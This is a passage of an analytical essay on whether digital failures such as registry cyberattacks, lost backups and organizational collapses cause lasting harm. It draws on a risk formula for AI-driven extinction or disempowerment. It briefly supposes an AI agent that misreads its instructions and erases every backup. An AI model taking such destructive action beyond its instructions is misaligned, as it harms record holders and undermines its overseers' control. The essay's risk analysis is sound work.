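Gradual disempowerment involves no outage, so the skeptics' evidence about repair says little about how likely it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, make this explicit with a formula. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence. The chance of reaching at least one of them is

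P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Here E is any of the three outcomes and C is a civilization-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that people avoid all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens, so 1 − Q is the chance that the catastrophe proves permanent. The last term is the chance of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, which includes gradual disempowerment.

The two Sienickis call the catastrophe part of the formula an accounting identity. It follows from the rules of probability, whatever the numbers are, and they supply no numbers. Purely for illustration, suppose that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and a 2 percent chance of proving permanent if it does, and that the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe is 0.1 percent. The total is then

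1% × 2% + 0.1% = 0.02% + 0.1% = 0.12%.

If better backups and faster repair halved the chance that a catastrophe proves permanent, from 2 percent to 1 percent, the total risk would fall only from 0.12 percent to 0.11 percent. Even if people could recover from every catastrophe, a risk of 0.1 percent would remain, because it comes from harm that involves no outage to repair.

With other numbers, repair matters much more. If a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening and a 20 percent chance of proving permanent, the total risk would be 2.1 percent, and perfect recovery would remove about 95 percent of it. The formula therefore can't show that repair is unimportant, but it does show that evidence about repair, however good, can't establish that the total risk is low.

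Repair could still affect outcomes that involve no catastrophe. Losing a voter roll for a week is nowhere near a civilizational catastrophe. But if the president used the loss as an excuse to delay the election, and the president's rule somehow spread to all of humanity and became permanent, the harm would be lasting even though no catastrophe had occurred. Restoring the roll faster might have prevented this by removing the excuse.

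The chance that a catastrophe proves permanent can also mislead on its own. Suppose defenders prevent half of all catastrophes, and people would have recovered from every one they prevent. In the first example, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while the chance that one proves permanent rises from 2 percent to 4 percent. Recovery now looks half as reliable by that measure, although there are fewer catastrophes and the overall risk of a permanent one, the product of the two chances, is still 0.02 percent.

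Sienicki and Sienicki require, much as Bostrom does, that anyone who predicts a permanent loss explain why people could not recover. Kulveit's group comes closest to explaining this. Kasirzadeh explains how a crisis could become very bad, and Manheim explains how a civilization could come to depend on things it can't easily replace, but neither explains why people could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim to meet the requirement themselves, since they offer a framework rather than a forecast.

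### Social failures with a digital trigger

A skeptic can reply that these are social failures with a digital trigger. No engineer can fix a president's refusal to hold an election. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in war, and in gradual disempowerment the software may do exactly what its owners ask. On this view, none of these failures is purely digital, so they don't disprove the claim that people always repair purely digital failures.

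Much of this is right. Gradual disempowerment isn't a digital failure under any reasonable definition, so it can support the premise that some changes sustain themselves, but it doesn't illustrate the whole argument. The voter roll failure, however, was purely digital because the first damage was to data, even though the worst consequences were political.

The skeptic could define a purely digital failure more narrowly, as one that harms only computers and data. But that would exclude most harm that outlasts the repair, so the claim that people always repair digital failures would be true largely by definition. The new definition also wouldn't change the harm to the voters. Johansmeyer's claim in War on the Rocks is more careful because it covers only economic losses.

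Sienicki and Sienicki answer a similar objection, that AI is "just software", by pointing out that software's effects depend on the decisions it informs and the actions it enables. Switching off a harmful system may prevent further damage without undoing what people have already done because of it.

Even if both sides agree that the lasting part of the harm is social, they can disagree about how much the digital trigger matters. A society as weak as the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario might have collapsed after a drought or a banking crisis instead, in which case preventing the cyberattack would only have delayed the collapse. The president might have found another excuse to postpone the election. The digital failure matters most if the society would not otherwise have collapsed, and those who expect lasting harm haven't shown that such a case has ever occurred on a civilizational scale.

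The two sides can also disagree about timing. Restoring the voter roll in a week may be fast enough if the president needs a month to replace the election commission, but not if the president needs only a weekend. This is close to Gartzke's point that an attacker has to follow up before the victim recovers. The skeptics expect such openings to be short and hard to use, while the other side thinks one could be enough if whoever used it could never be removed.

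If the skeptics are right, a government mostly needs faster ways to restore its computers. Otherwise it also needs protections that work while the computers are down, such as a printed voter roll and an election date that no president can move.

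## Whether lost or corrupted records can be rebuilt

The engineers in the last example could restore the voter roll because a complete backup had survived. Without one, officials would have had to register every voter again. Many other records, such as old court judgments, would be permanently lost if no copy survived. Lasting harm from lost records would therefore require a failure that destroys every copy, or one that introduces errors that spread to the copies before anyone notices.

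### Why copies protect, and when they don't

Suppose a land registry keeps three copies of its database, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, so that losing one copy makes it no likelier that the registry loses the others, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

1% × 1% × 1% = 0.0001%, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one administrator's password gives access to all three copies, and that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone uses it to erase them. This could be a thief, an angry employee or an AI agent that has misread its instructions. The chance of losing all three copies rises to just over 0.1 percent, about a thousand times what it was, although each copy on its own is almost as safe as before.

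Adding more copies under the same password hardly helps. A fourth would cut the risk of independent failures from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but the thief could still erase all four, so the total would stay at about one in a thousand. Putting one of the original three copies beyond the password's reach helps far more. The thief could then erase only two, and the third would have to fail by itself. The chance of total loss becomes roughly

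0.1% × 1% + 0.0001% = 0.0011%, or about one in 90,000.

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any shared cause of failure, such as a building, a supplier's faulty update, or a manager who decides that backups cost too much.

Some of the most independent copies were never meant as backups. In the earlier bank example, most of the missing payments survived in other companies' ledgers. A homeowner may have a paper deed in a drawer, which an attacker with a stolen password can't erase. Such copies are scattered, incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so rebuilding from them is slow and someone has to judge which version is right.

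### Four national failures

Ukraine's Ministry of Justice runs about 60 state databases, including registers of births, marriages and property. On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack shut down the most important ones, and Ukrainian officials suspect Russian military intelligence. The hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data they reached, including backups on servers in Poland, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024). If that was true, keeping copies in another country did not protect the data from the attack.

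The ministry replied that it still had backups, and an official quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks* said that, by a preliminary estimate, no register data had been lost. Notaries could register wills and inheritances again by 30 December. The last of the critical registers came back on 20 January, 32 days after the attack. Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* reports that Justice Minister Olha Stefanishyna again insisted that no data had been lost.

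The hackers had a motive to exaggerate the damage, and the ministry had one to play it down. But nobody could have recreated a country's property titles from scratch in a month, so at least one nearly complete copy almost certainly survived. A few missing entries could still be discovered when somebody tries to sell a house.

Even with the backups restored, the ministry was still adding data from the outage when the registers reopened, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. Notaries had carried out some procedures without the registers and had five business days to enter them afterwards. While the property register was down, people could not buy or sell real estate or take out long leases, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*, and most transactions had to wait. Backups also could not make stolen information secret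 again. A former justice minister said that most of it was already public, but that the hackers had also got into a closed register that can reveal adoptions, which Ukrainian law keeps secret.

Russia had suffered a similar attack two months earlier. On 7 October 2024 BO Team, a pro-Ukrainian hacking group, broke into Pravosudiye, the national system for managing court cases, and put it out of action for a month. Russia's Audit Chamber later reported that the attack had deleted nearly 89 million files, about a third of the archive. Antoniuk reports in *Attack claimed by pro-Ukraine hackers reportedly erases a third of Russian court* that the system kept all its data and copies in a single data centre, and that its websites had not had an external security check since 2015.

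The deleted files came from a database that combined decisions from courts across the country. Russian media reported that the missing decisions should still be available on the websites of district and local courts, though recombining them could be difficult. If so, people can still find the judgment in their own case, but lawyers and journalists can't search the whole archive until somebody rebuilds it.

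The word "should" matters here because neither Antoniuk nor Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024*, which quotes the Audit Chamber's finding, reports how many files the local sites actually hold. The attack also disrupted the court websites, so these copies were not fully independent of the central archive. A more thorough attacker might have erased them too.

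Indonesia came closer to losing records that existed nowhere else. On 20 June 2024, ransomware hit a temporary national data centre in Surabaya that served about 280 agencies. The attackers demanded $8 million, and the government refused to pay. The communications minister then told parliament that the ministry had backups of only 2 percent of the affected data. Analysts thought the government would have to collect the other 98 percent again, at great expense (Tanamal and Sekar, 2024, *Public urge immediate data collection after ransomware attack*).

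Two weeks after the attack, the hackers apologized and released the decryption key for free. The ministry said that the key worked and that it was trying to recover all the data, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Indonesia's Biggest Cyber-Attack Prompts Data Center Audit* (2024). Indonesia could therefore expect to get most of its data back, but only because the hackers had changed their minds. If they had used a wiper, they would have had no key to release.

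Some of the data could have been replaced even without the decryption key. A ministry could have asked students to reapply for their scholarships, for example. Travel histories would have been harder to rebuild. They were in an immigration system that the attack reached, and millions of travellers could not be expected to remember accurately when they entered the country. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* points out that the civil registry escaped because a different ministry kept it elsewhere. Keeping registries apart limited the damage even though several agencies had no backups.

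The South Korean case began with a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. Because the cause was physical, the case is evidence only of what happens after a government loses data, not of how much damage a digital failure can do. Engineers restored all 709 affected systems in 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

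The government could not restore the 858 terabytes stored on G-Drive, an online store where 125,000 officials kept working files. The loss came to about 7 gigabytes per user. An interior ministry official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* said that G-Drive, unlike the other systems, had no backup because it was large, low-performance storage. One ministry had reportedly kept all its work there. The interior ministry believes that final reports survived, because officials also file documents that need approval in a separate system called Onnara.

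The G-Drive files are the clearest permanent loss in the four countries, since no realistic effort will recover most of the drafts and notes that existed only there. But the South Korean state kept functioning, and probably few people lost any rights. The government had backed up the systems it considered important but not G-Drive, which it considered less important. Backing up selectively is a reasonable way to save money if officials know which files matter, but they don't always know, as shown by the ministry that kept everything on G-Drive.

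The skeptics can fairly count the other three cases as recoveries, or likely ones, but the reasons were very different. Ukraine had prepared, Russia seems to have benefited from the way its courts happened to publish their decisions, and Indonesia was lucky. Ukraine is therefore much better evidence than Indonesia that the next country will recover too.

Governments learn from these failures. Indonesia's president ordered immediate backups of the national data centres, and South Korea's parliament approved 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and gradually move the ageing Daejeon centre. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council has adopted decisions requiring backup copies of state data to be stored. These measures make a repeat less likely in those countries, but Indonesia and South Korea acted only after a failure had exposed the gap, and other countries may have the same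 gap without knowing it.

### Two losses of paper records

Two older losses of records can show the effects after several generations, which the four recent cases can't. Both older losses, however, involved paper and physical destruction.

Ireland's Public Record Office opened in Dublin in 1867 as a purpose-built archive. Its staff worried about fire and had replaced the wooden shelves with steel by 1884. At Easter 1922, opponents of Ireland's treaty with Britain occupied the Four Courts, the complex where the office stood. On 30 June, in the opening battle of the civil war, an explosion and fire gutted the main store despite the steel shelving and destroyed records going back seven centuries.

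Herbert Wood, who ran the office, wrote that gathering the records under one roof had made their destruction possible, as Crooks, Reid and Wallace recount in *The Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland*. Their project has been searching archives across Ireland and abroad for replacements since 2017. The results vary enormously between sets of records. The figure for the 19th-century census comes from a Trinity College Dublin announcement (2025).

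| Records | What the office held | What researchers have recovered | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| State papers, 1592–1643 | Five volumes returned from Philadelphia | The text of all five | Full copies kept in London |
| Religious census of 1766 | Nearly 800 returns | More than half, in whole or part | 59 surviving originals and genealogists' notes |
| 19th-century census | Millions of names | About 60,000 names | Transcriptions in Dublin and Belfast |

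How much could be recovered depended mostly on whether somebody had copied the records before 1922, often for unrelated reasons. For example, the genealogist Tenison Groves took notes on the 1766 census that historians now use to replace returns that burned. For the 19th-century census, which mattered to far more families, the recovered names are at most about 3 percent of those lost.

Trinity College Dublin's *Over half a million historical records now freely available* (2026) reports that the project had put 544,000 records online by June 2026, drawing on more than 100 archives. Some of these records are only printed summaries of the originals. Reconstruction can also be slow. A census entry put online in 2025 came too late for a family that needed it in 1930, and most of the lost names will probably never be recovered.

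The fire therefore destroyed much of the census permanently, but it is much harder to argue that it did harm on the scale of a civilization. Ireland built a stable state without most of its old archive, and there is no obvious way to separate the effects of the lost records from those of the civil war.

Cambodia lost records people needed to prove what they owned. Sekiguchi and Hatsukano (2013) report in *Land conflicts and land registration in Cambodia* that 76.9 percent of farm families in the 1962 census had official documents proving their land rights. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled from April 1975 to January 1979, abolished private ownership and destroyed all the land records.

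The next government treated land as state property and distributed it to groups of farmers, regardless of who had owned it before 1979. Private ownership began to return in 1989. About 4.5 million people applied to register land, but only an estimated 51,000, roughly 1 percent, had received certificates by 1998. In a sample of 86 land disputes that newspapers reported in 2008, the people involved had official proof of ownership in only 2. Some disputes turned violent, and five villagers died during an attempted eviction in 2005.

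Registration has since sped up. In July 2026 Prime Minister Hun Manet told officials to finish surveying and registering land nationwide by the end of the year and to hand out the remaining titles by 2027, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *PM Hun Manet Urges Completion of Nationwide Land Survey and Registration*. If they succeed, Cambodia will have a complete land register again almost half a century after the Khmer Rouge fell. The new register will replace the old one rather than restore it, since the new titles do not return land to the families who held it in 1962.

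Cambodia does not prove that losing a registry can by itself disrupt a society for fifty years, because the Khmer Rouge also killed people on an enormous scale and drove others from their homes. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) notes that most land professionals died or fled in the same period, leaving few people who could rebuild the records.

The governments of the time did not want to rebuild them either. Even a perfect copy of the 1962 titles would have made little difference in the 1980s, when officials gave out land without regard to earlier ownership. They also failed to record who received it, which later made claims based on long possession hard to prove. Sekiguchi and Hatsukano blame much of the trouble on this failure and on the clash between customary rights and modern land law. Some of the worst trouble came from records that nobody had made, and some people were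 well placed to gain from the confusion.

If a land registry were wiped in a peaceful country, the owners would still be living in their houses, with neighbours, lenders and tax officials who knew them. Occupation would itself be evidence of ownership. Cambodia lost the link between people and their land so completely that nobody tried to restore it, but that took a revolution and mass killing.

### When the backups copy the error

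In all of these cases somebody noticed the loss almost at once. Staff who find files missing know they need a backup and roughly when the damage happened. But they may go on using records that are wrong, and every new backup then contains the errors too.

Suppose a registry makes a backup every month and keeps the last twelve. A hidden fault begins to alter a few entries each week, and staff discover it after fifteen months. By then the oldest backup is a year old and already contains three months of errors, so the registry has no clean backup.

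Keeping backups for two years would have preserved a clean copy, but restoring it would also erase fifteen months of genuine sales and mortgages. To recover those, staff would need a reliable log of every change and who made it, so that they could repeat the genuine changes on the clean copy. If the fault had also corrupted the log, they would have to check entries one at a time against deeds and lenders' files.

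*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical global disaster based on this problem. A disgruntled employee at Sybil, a fictional company that makes the world's leading database software, hides a logic bomb in a routine upgrade. A logic bomb is harmful code inside a legitimate program that acts only under certain conditions. Customers install the upgrade because they trust the supplier.

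The code makes some calculations wrong by up to 10 percent in either direction, but only when one of the numbers involved matches the last three digits of the computer's serial number. When a user reports a strange result, support staff repeat the calculation on another machine, see nothing wrong, and offer no help. Many companies blame the hardware and buy new servers, which usually makes the problem seem to disappear.

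Meanwhile the errors spread into engineering designs, drug trials, trading models and backups. When Sybil finally finds the code, it quickly releases a clean version, but this doesn't repair the data that the old version has already corrupted. Some companies restore their last clean backup and lose many months of work, but most have no clean backup. A few have to ask their customers for the data again, and nobody can ever be sure that every error is gone.

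Ruffle and colleagues estimated the cost of four versions of the scenario with a model of the world economy.

| Version | Relative strength of the shock | Time undetected | Length of recession | Output lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 15 months | 6 months | $4.5 trillion |
| S2 | 1.5 | 15 months | 9 months | $7.4 trillion |
| S3 | 1.75 | 15 months | 9 months | $8.8 trillion |
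| X1 | 1.75 | 24 months | 12 months | $15 trillion |

Making the shock 75 percent stronger adds $4.3 trillion to the loss. Leaving the stronger shock undetected for another nine months adds $6.2 trillion more. In this model, finding the errors early is worth at least as much as limiting the harm they do.

The dollar figures depend on stated assumptions. Ruffle and colleagues assume that Sybil has about half of the world market and 300,000 business customers. They used their own judgement to score how much each industry relies on its databases, and they chose the size of the shocks to productivity, share prices and consumer spending. They put the chance of an event this severe at about one in a hundred per year, but admit that they did not determine this rigorously. They describe the scenario as a stress test rather than a prediction.

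Even under these assumptions, the recession lasts no more than a year. By the same measure, the financial crisis of 2007–2008 cost $20 trillion, more than the worst version of Sybil would. The scenario describes permanent damage to some data and a lasting loss of trust in computers, but its economic model gives little support for a permanent collapse.

The employee also has to leave ordinary bookkeeping mostly alone, because accountants check it every day and would soon spot errors. Frequent checking also protects many of the most important records. Millions of people look at their bank balances and would quickly complain if one were wrong. Errors can stay hidden long enough to reach every backup only if they are in numbers that few people check.

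Some important records go unread for decades. If the same family stays in a house, nobody may look at its title for forty years. Slow corruption of a land registry could therefore go unnoticed until no intact backup remained, and come to light only as people sold or inherited their homes. Paper deeds would settle many of these cases, but countries that have stopped issuing them would have less evidence to use.

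Smaller silent failures have already happened. An error in a financial model at National Australia Bank went unnoticed for two years and led to a write-down of more than a billion dollars in 2001. In 2013 David Kriesel reported that some Xerox scanners were changing numbers in the documents they scanned. Ruffle and colleagues based parts of their scenario on these cases. The cases show that errors can stay hidden as long as the scenario requires, but not that the same error could spread unnoticed through most of the world's large companies.

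In 2022 the Bank of England asked financial firms to work through an imaginary attack in which an insider helped to change payees' details at two firms at once, sending payments to the wrong people. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) report in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* that the main lesson for records was that firms need a source of clean data, often from the organizations that run the payment systems, and tools for comparing it with their own. The test also supported the view that rushing to restore payments by the end of the day can sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline. Fast repair is normally one of the skeptics' best arguments, but it can spread the damage if the data are wrong.

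This was a desktop exercise that assumed the firms had already detected the attack, so it tested how they would sort good data from bad but not how long they would take to detect it.

American banks have prepared for the loss of all their ordinary backups. In 2014 a wiper attack on Sony Pictures destroyed the company's backups along with its main systems, and Sony needed 27 days to restore basic operations. A later exercise with the US Treasury simulated a similar attack on banks. The industry responded by founding Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit that sets standards for emergency copies of customer accounts (Sheltered Harbor, *Norges Overview Deck*, 2025).

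Under Sheltered Harbor's plan, each member bank copies its account data every day into a standard format, encrypts the copy and puts it in a store that is cut off from the network and can't be overwritten. If the bank's own systems and backups all fail, a partner can load the copy and let customers use their money while the bank rebuilds. The founders first planned to put every bank's data in one underground bunker, but dropped the idea because the bunker would have been a single point of failure, according to American Banker's *Banks' underground data vault is evolving*. By Sheltered Harbor's own count, its members hold about 72 percent of US deposit accounts.

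These vaults are the copy in the earlier calculation that the stolen password can't reach. They are less useful against silent corruption. Nobody can alter yesterday's copy, but it includes any balances that were already wrong. Sheltered Harbor requires checks on incoming data, which can presumably catch a damaged file but not a false balance that looks plausible.

Backups can also simply fail when somebody needs them. Steve Rubinow, a former chief information officer of the stock exchange company NYSE Euronext, told American Banker that he had seen too many schemes report success with every backup until a crisis came. Sheltered Harbor addresses this risk through certification, which requires outside auditors to check that members follow the standard, according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*.

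### What would settle the question

A purely digital failure would be strong evidence that such failures can cause lasting harm if it destroyed or corrupted records that most people in a country relied on, such as land titles, and courts still couldn't resolve a large share of the resulting claims ten years later. None of the four national failures comes close. Indonesia's might have been a weaker example if the attackers had withheld the decryption key.

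Another successful recovery would help the skeptics only a little, because it might have depended on a backup or luck that the next victim would lack. A land registry could run a better test without waiting for a disaster. It could choose 10,000 entries at random, ask a team to rebuild them using only deeds, lenders' files, tax records and interviews, and compare the results with the real entries.

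If the team rebuilt 99.9 percent of records correctly, a country with ten million titles could expect about 10,000 errors or disputes after a total loss, which its courts could probably work through. At 90 percent there would be a million, and many owners might die before a judge heard their case. The team should also repeat the test without any source that shares a supplier or data centre with the registry, since a real failure might destroy both.

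To test whether it could recover from silent corruption, the registry could plant known errors in a duplicate of its database, have staff do their normal work with it, and measure how long they took to notice. If they found nearly all the errors within two months and the registry kept its backups for two years, it would almost always have a clean copy to restore. If many errors were still unnoticed after three years, every backup from the last two years would contain them, even if there were a hundred.

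## Whether institutions destroyed by a digital failure come back

An organization can collapse even after its engineers have fixed the original fault, because by then it may owe more than it can pay or its customers may have left. Five organizations that ended after digital failures between 2011 and 2023 illustrate this. None was large enough for its loss to change the course of a society, but what happened to the work they did is some guide to larger failures.

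### How five organizations ended

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains how one missed installation ruined the firm. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on.

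On 1 August, customers' orders set off the old function. It should have stopped once each order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It had no automatic limit on its total exposure, and nobody had acted on the 97 internal e-mails about the error sent before the market opened.

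Stopping the software didn't cancel the trades, because Knight had made them with other investors. The company lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it. Within days a group of firms put in $400 million in exchange for 73 percent of the company, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight is a Market Maker Once Again*. One of those firms, a rival called GETCO, merged with Knight the following July. Knight is therefore a borderline case. The independent company was gone within a year, but its trading business survived as a subsidiary of the merged company.

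Money could not have saved DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities issue the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), someone probably used the Google certificate to intercept hundreds of thousands of Google sessions from Iran.

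DigiNotar could not identify all of its false certificates, so it could not cancel those and keep the rest. The hacker had controlled all eight of its certificate servers, and the investigators who found 531 false certificates could not rule out others, SecurityWeek reports. Browser makers could protect their users only by rejecting everything DigiNotar had issued, which left the company with nothing to sell. DigiNotar's parent company had said it expected the effect on this part of the business to be minimal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the false Google certificate came to light.

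DigiNotar had neglected basic security and known about the break-in since July. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, also blames weak oversight and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage.

Code Spaces, which stored programmers' code and advertised a full recovery plan, lost most of its customers' data within 12 hours in June 2014. An intruder got into the control panel for the computers it rented from Amazon and demanded a ransom. When staff tried to change the passwords, the intruder, who had prepared spare logins, began deleting files, according to Softpedia's *Amazon EC2 Console Breach Shuts Down Code Hosting Service*. The intruder could also reach the backups, including some that the company described as offsite. In its closing statement, reprinted in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (2014), the company said it hoped to reinstate one day the "service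 and credibility" it once had.

KNP was a British haulage group with about 500 trucks, and its best-known firm, Knights of Old, was 158 years old. In 2023 hackers guessed an employee's password and locked the company out of its systems. Container News' *Ransomware attack sinks 158-year-old transport firm* reports that experts estimated the ransom could have been as high as £5 million, which KNP could not pay. About 700 people lost their jobs.

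The law firm Lewis Silkin's *One cyber incident away from insolvency* (2023) noted at the time that KNP was apparently already struggling before the attack. The group's insolvency administrators did call the attack the catalyst for its collapse, and later reports often blame that one weak password.

St. Margaret's Health, which ran two small hospitals in rural Illinois, was the slowest of the five to close. Ransomware hit its Spring Valley hospital in February 2021. An executive said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attack causes Illinois hospital to close* that the hospital's computers were down for at least 14 weeks, during which it could not send any claims to insurers. Staff then needed months to catch up on the billing. The hospital closed for good on 16 June 2023, more than two years after the attack and long after its computers were working again.

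The second hospital, in the nearby city of Peru, escaped the ransomware because it ran on separate systems (Paganini, 2023, *St. Margaret’s Health is the first hospital to cite a cyberattack*). This protected its records but not its owner's finances, and it closed on the same day as the first hospital.

St. Margaret's also blamed pandemic staffing costs and supply problems, according to CBS News' *Central Illinois hospital closing after 2021 ransomware attack*, and many rural hospitals that were never attacked were in financial trouble too. St. Margaret's might have closed a few years later anyway, and so might KNP. These two cases are therefore weaker evidence than Code Spaces or DigiNotar that a digital failure can end an organization by itself.

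### The organization and its function

An organization's function is the work that other people rely on it to do. All five were permanently lost as independent organizations, but others took over most of their functions.

The New York Stock Exchange had made Knight responsible for keeping trading orderly in 680 securities. On 6 August 2012, five days after Knight's failure, the exchange put GETCO in charge of them, according to NYSE Euronext (2012). GETCO already had 896 securities, so its load rose by about three-quarters. The exchange returned all 680 to Knight a week later, when Knight's rescue was complete. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital to Fully Resume NYSE and NYSE MKT Designated Market Maker* (2012) reports that responsibility for staff and systems also returned to Knight. GETCO therefore seems to have mostly supervised Knight's existing operation rather than replaced it, which would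 explain how GETCO coped with the extra load.

DigiNotar was harder to replace, although hundreds of other companies issued certificates. The Dutch tax authorities, the national login system and the notaries who filed entries in the land register all used its certificates and could not all switch at once. Law professor Nico van Eijk's *The DigiNotar Case* (SCL, 2013) describes how the government took over the running of the company and gradually moved its users to other suppliers. The government also arranged for Microsoft to delay the update that would have blocked DigiNotar's certificates, because officials preferred certificates that might be false to having none. Lawyers were told to file court documents on paper. Some DigiNotar certificates were still in use in January 2013.

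Code Spaces' customers could move to another host straight away, but the new host couldn't restore their code. At least two game developers lost code, according to Game Developer's *Cloud source host Code Spaces hacked, developers lose code*. How much a customer lost probably depended on the software they used to track changes. Git normally gives each programmer a copy of the project's whole history, whereas Subversion usually keeps the history only on the host's server, and the intruder had destroyed most of the Subversion projects.

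Other hauliers presumably took over KNP's freight, since the trucks and drivers were still there and the trade has many competitors. A hospital is harder to replace because patients have to reach it. St. Margaret's directed patients to hospitals in Mendota, Princeton and Ottawa run by another Catholic group, OSF HealthCare, which had also signed a nonbinding letter of intent to buy the Peru site (DistilINFO, *Illinois rural Catholic hospitals forced to close operations after cyberattack*, 2023). The region still had hospital care, but people in Spring Valley had to travel further for it, which can matter a great deal in an emergency. The mayor said the closure would have a profound impact (Southwick, *After cyberattack and other financial woes, an Illinois hospital closes its doors*, 2023).

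These cases mostly favour the skeptics, as long as the function matters more than who performs it. Few people care which company delivers their parcels or vouches for a website, but people may care a lot about who runs a court or an election. In the earlier voter-roll example, the president's new election commission has taken over the old one's function on paper, but the country is worse off than it was before.

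### When no provider is left

Replacement needs survivors. Suppose that ten hospitals of equal size serve a region, and that each could treat 20 percent more patients than it does now. If computer failures close some of them, the rest can take over all the patients only if

(10 − k) × 1.2 ≥ 10,

where k is the number that have closed. This holds for one closure but not for two.

| Hospitals closed | Share of patients the others could treat | Patients left without care |
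|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108% | none |
| 2 | 96% | 4% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, and real hospitals can absorb more patients by postponing routine operations. But the table shows why we can learn little about many hospitals failing at once from watching them fail one at a time. If the ten hospitals closed in different decades, and each reopened before the next closed, no patient would go without care. People who saw all ten closures could conclude that the system was very robust.

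Survivors also supply money and skills. Other financial firms provided the $400 million that saved Knight. If the same faulty software had hit all of them on the same morning, they would have had nothing to spare, and GETCO could not have looked after Knight's stocks.

On the other hand, some of the five would probably have been more likely to survive if others like them had failed at the same time. DigiNotar failed because browser makers could do without it. They could hardly have rejected every certificate authority, since that would have stopped online banking and shopping. They would more likely have kept accepting doubtful certificates, as the Dutch government did, while the companies cleaned up. A government that lets one rural hospital close might also lend money to all its hospitals if none of them could send bills.

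A joint failure therefore removes the usual replacements, but it also removes the competitors that customers would leave for and gives governments a strong reason to pay for a rescue. The people who used to perform the function would then have to restart it. No digital failure has tested this on a large scale, so the best evidence comes from physical destruction.

### Bombed cities

In 2002, the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein published a study of how Japanese cities recovered from the Second World War. American bombers had attacked 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. Davis and Weinstein compared growth during and after the war across 303 cities, about 80 percent of which the bombing had barely touched.

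They measured each city's share of the population, and asked how much of a wartime loss was still there years later. If ρ is the fraction of the loss that persists, then

growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × growth during the war + other influences.

If losses are permanent, ρ is 1 and the multiplier is 0, so a bombed city grows no faster afterwards than any other. If cities recover completely, ρ is 0 and the multiplier is −1. Cities also shrink or grow in wartime for reasons unrelated to bombs, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of each city's wartime change in size they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

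After adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate, they estimated a multiplier of −0.76 for 1947–1960 and −1.03 for 1947–1965. A city would thus have regained about three-quarters of its lost share by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government rebuilding money explains little of this recovery.

In most cities, nearly all the missing people were refugees who could come home. But the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 percent of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5 percent in Nagasaki, and both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends.

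A city's size is more like a function than an organization, because Hiroshima could regain its population even if none of its old shops, newspapers or companies reopened. The study therefore supports the view that people rebuild what they need, but it offers almost no evidence on whether they rebuild the same institutions.

Later research also gives reasons for caution. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, found that although the atomic bomb destroyed almost every building within two kilometres of Hiroshima's centre, the area was the city's economic hub again within five years. The site's natural advantages, such as access to water, did not explain the recovery. In their model, people returned because a busy centre is a good place to live and work, and they expected others to return. The same model has a second stable outcome, in which the centre stays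 empty because everybody expects it to.

Takeda and Yamagishi add that studies of shocks other than wartime destruction often find lasting effects, perhaps because people don't share an expectation of rebuilding. Wartime destruction can have lasting effects too. West German cities recovered from bombing much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not follow the same pattern, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

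Expectations probably matter even more after a digital failure. A bank or an online marketplace is useful mainly because other people use it, and customers can switch to another in minutes. This makes it easier for banking or trade to continue elsewhere, but harder for the damaged organization to win its customers back. If every provider has failed, customers have no rival to switch to, and recovery may depend on whether people expect the old system to be worth returning to.

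### Bombed buildings and dismissed scientists

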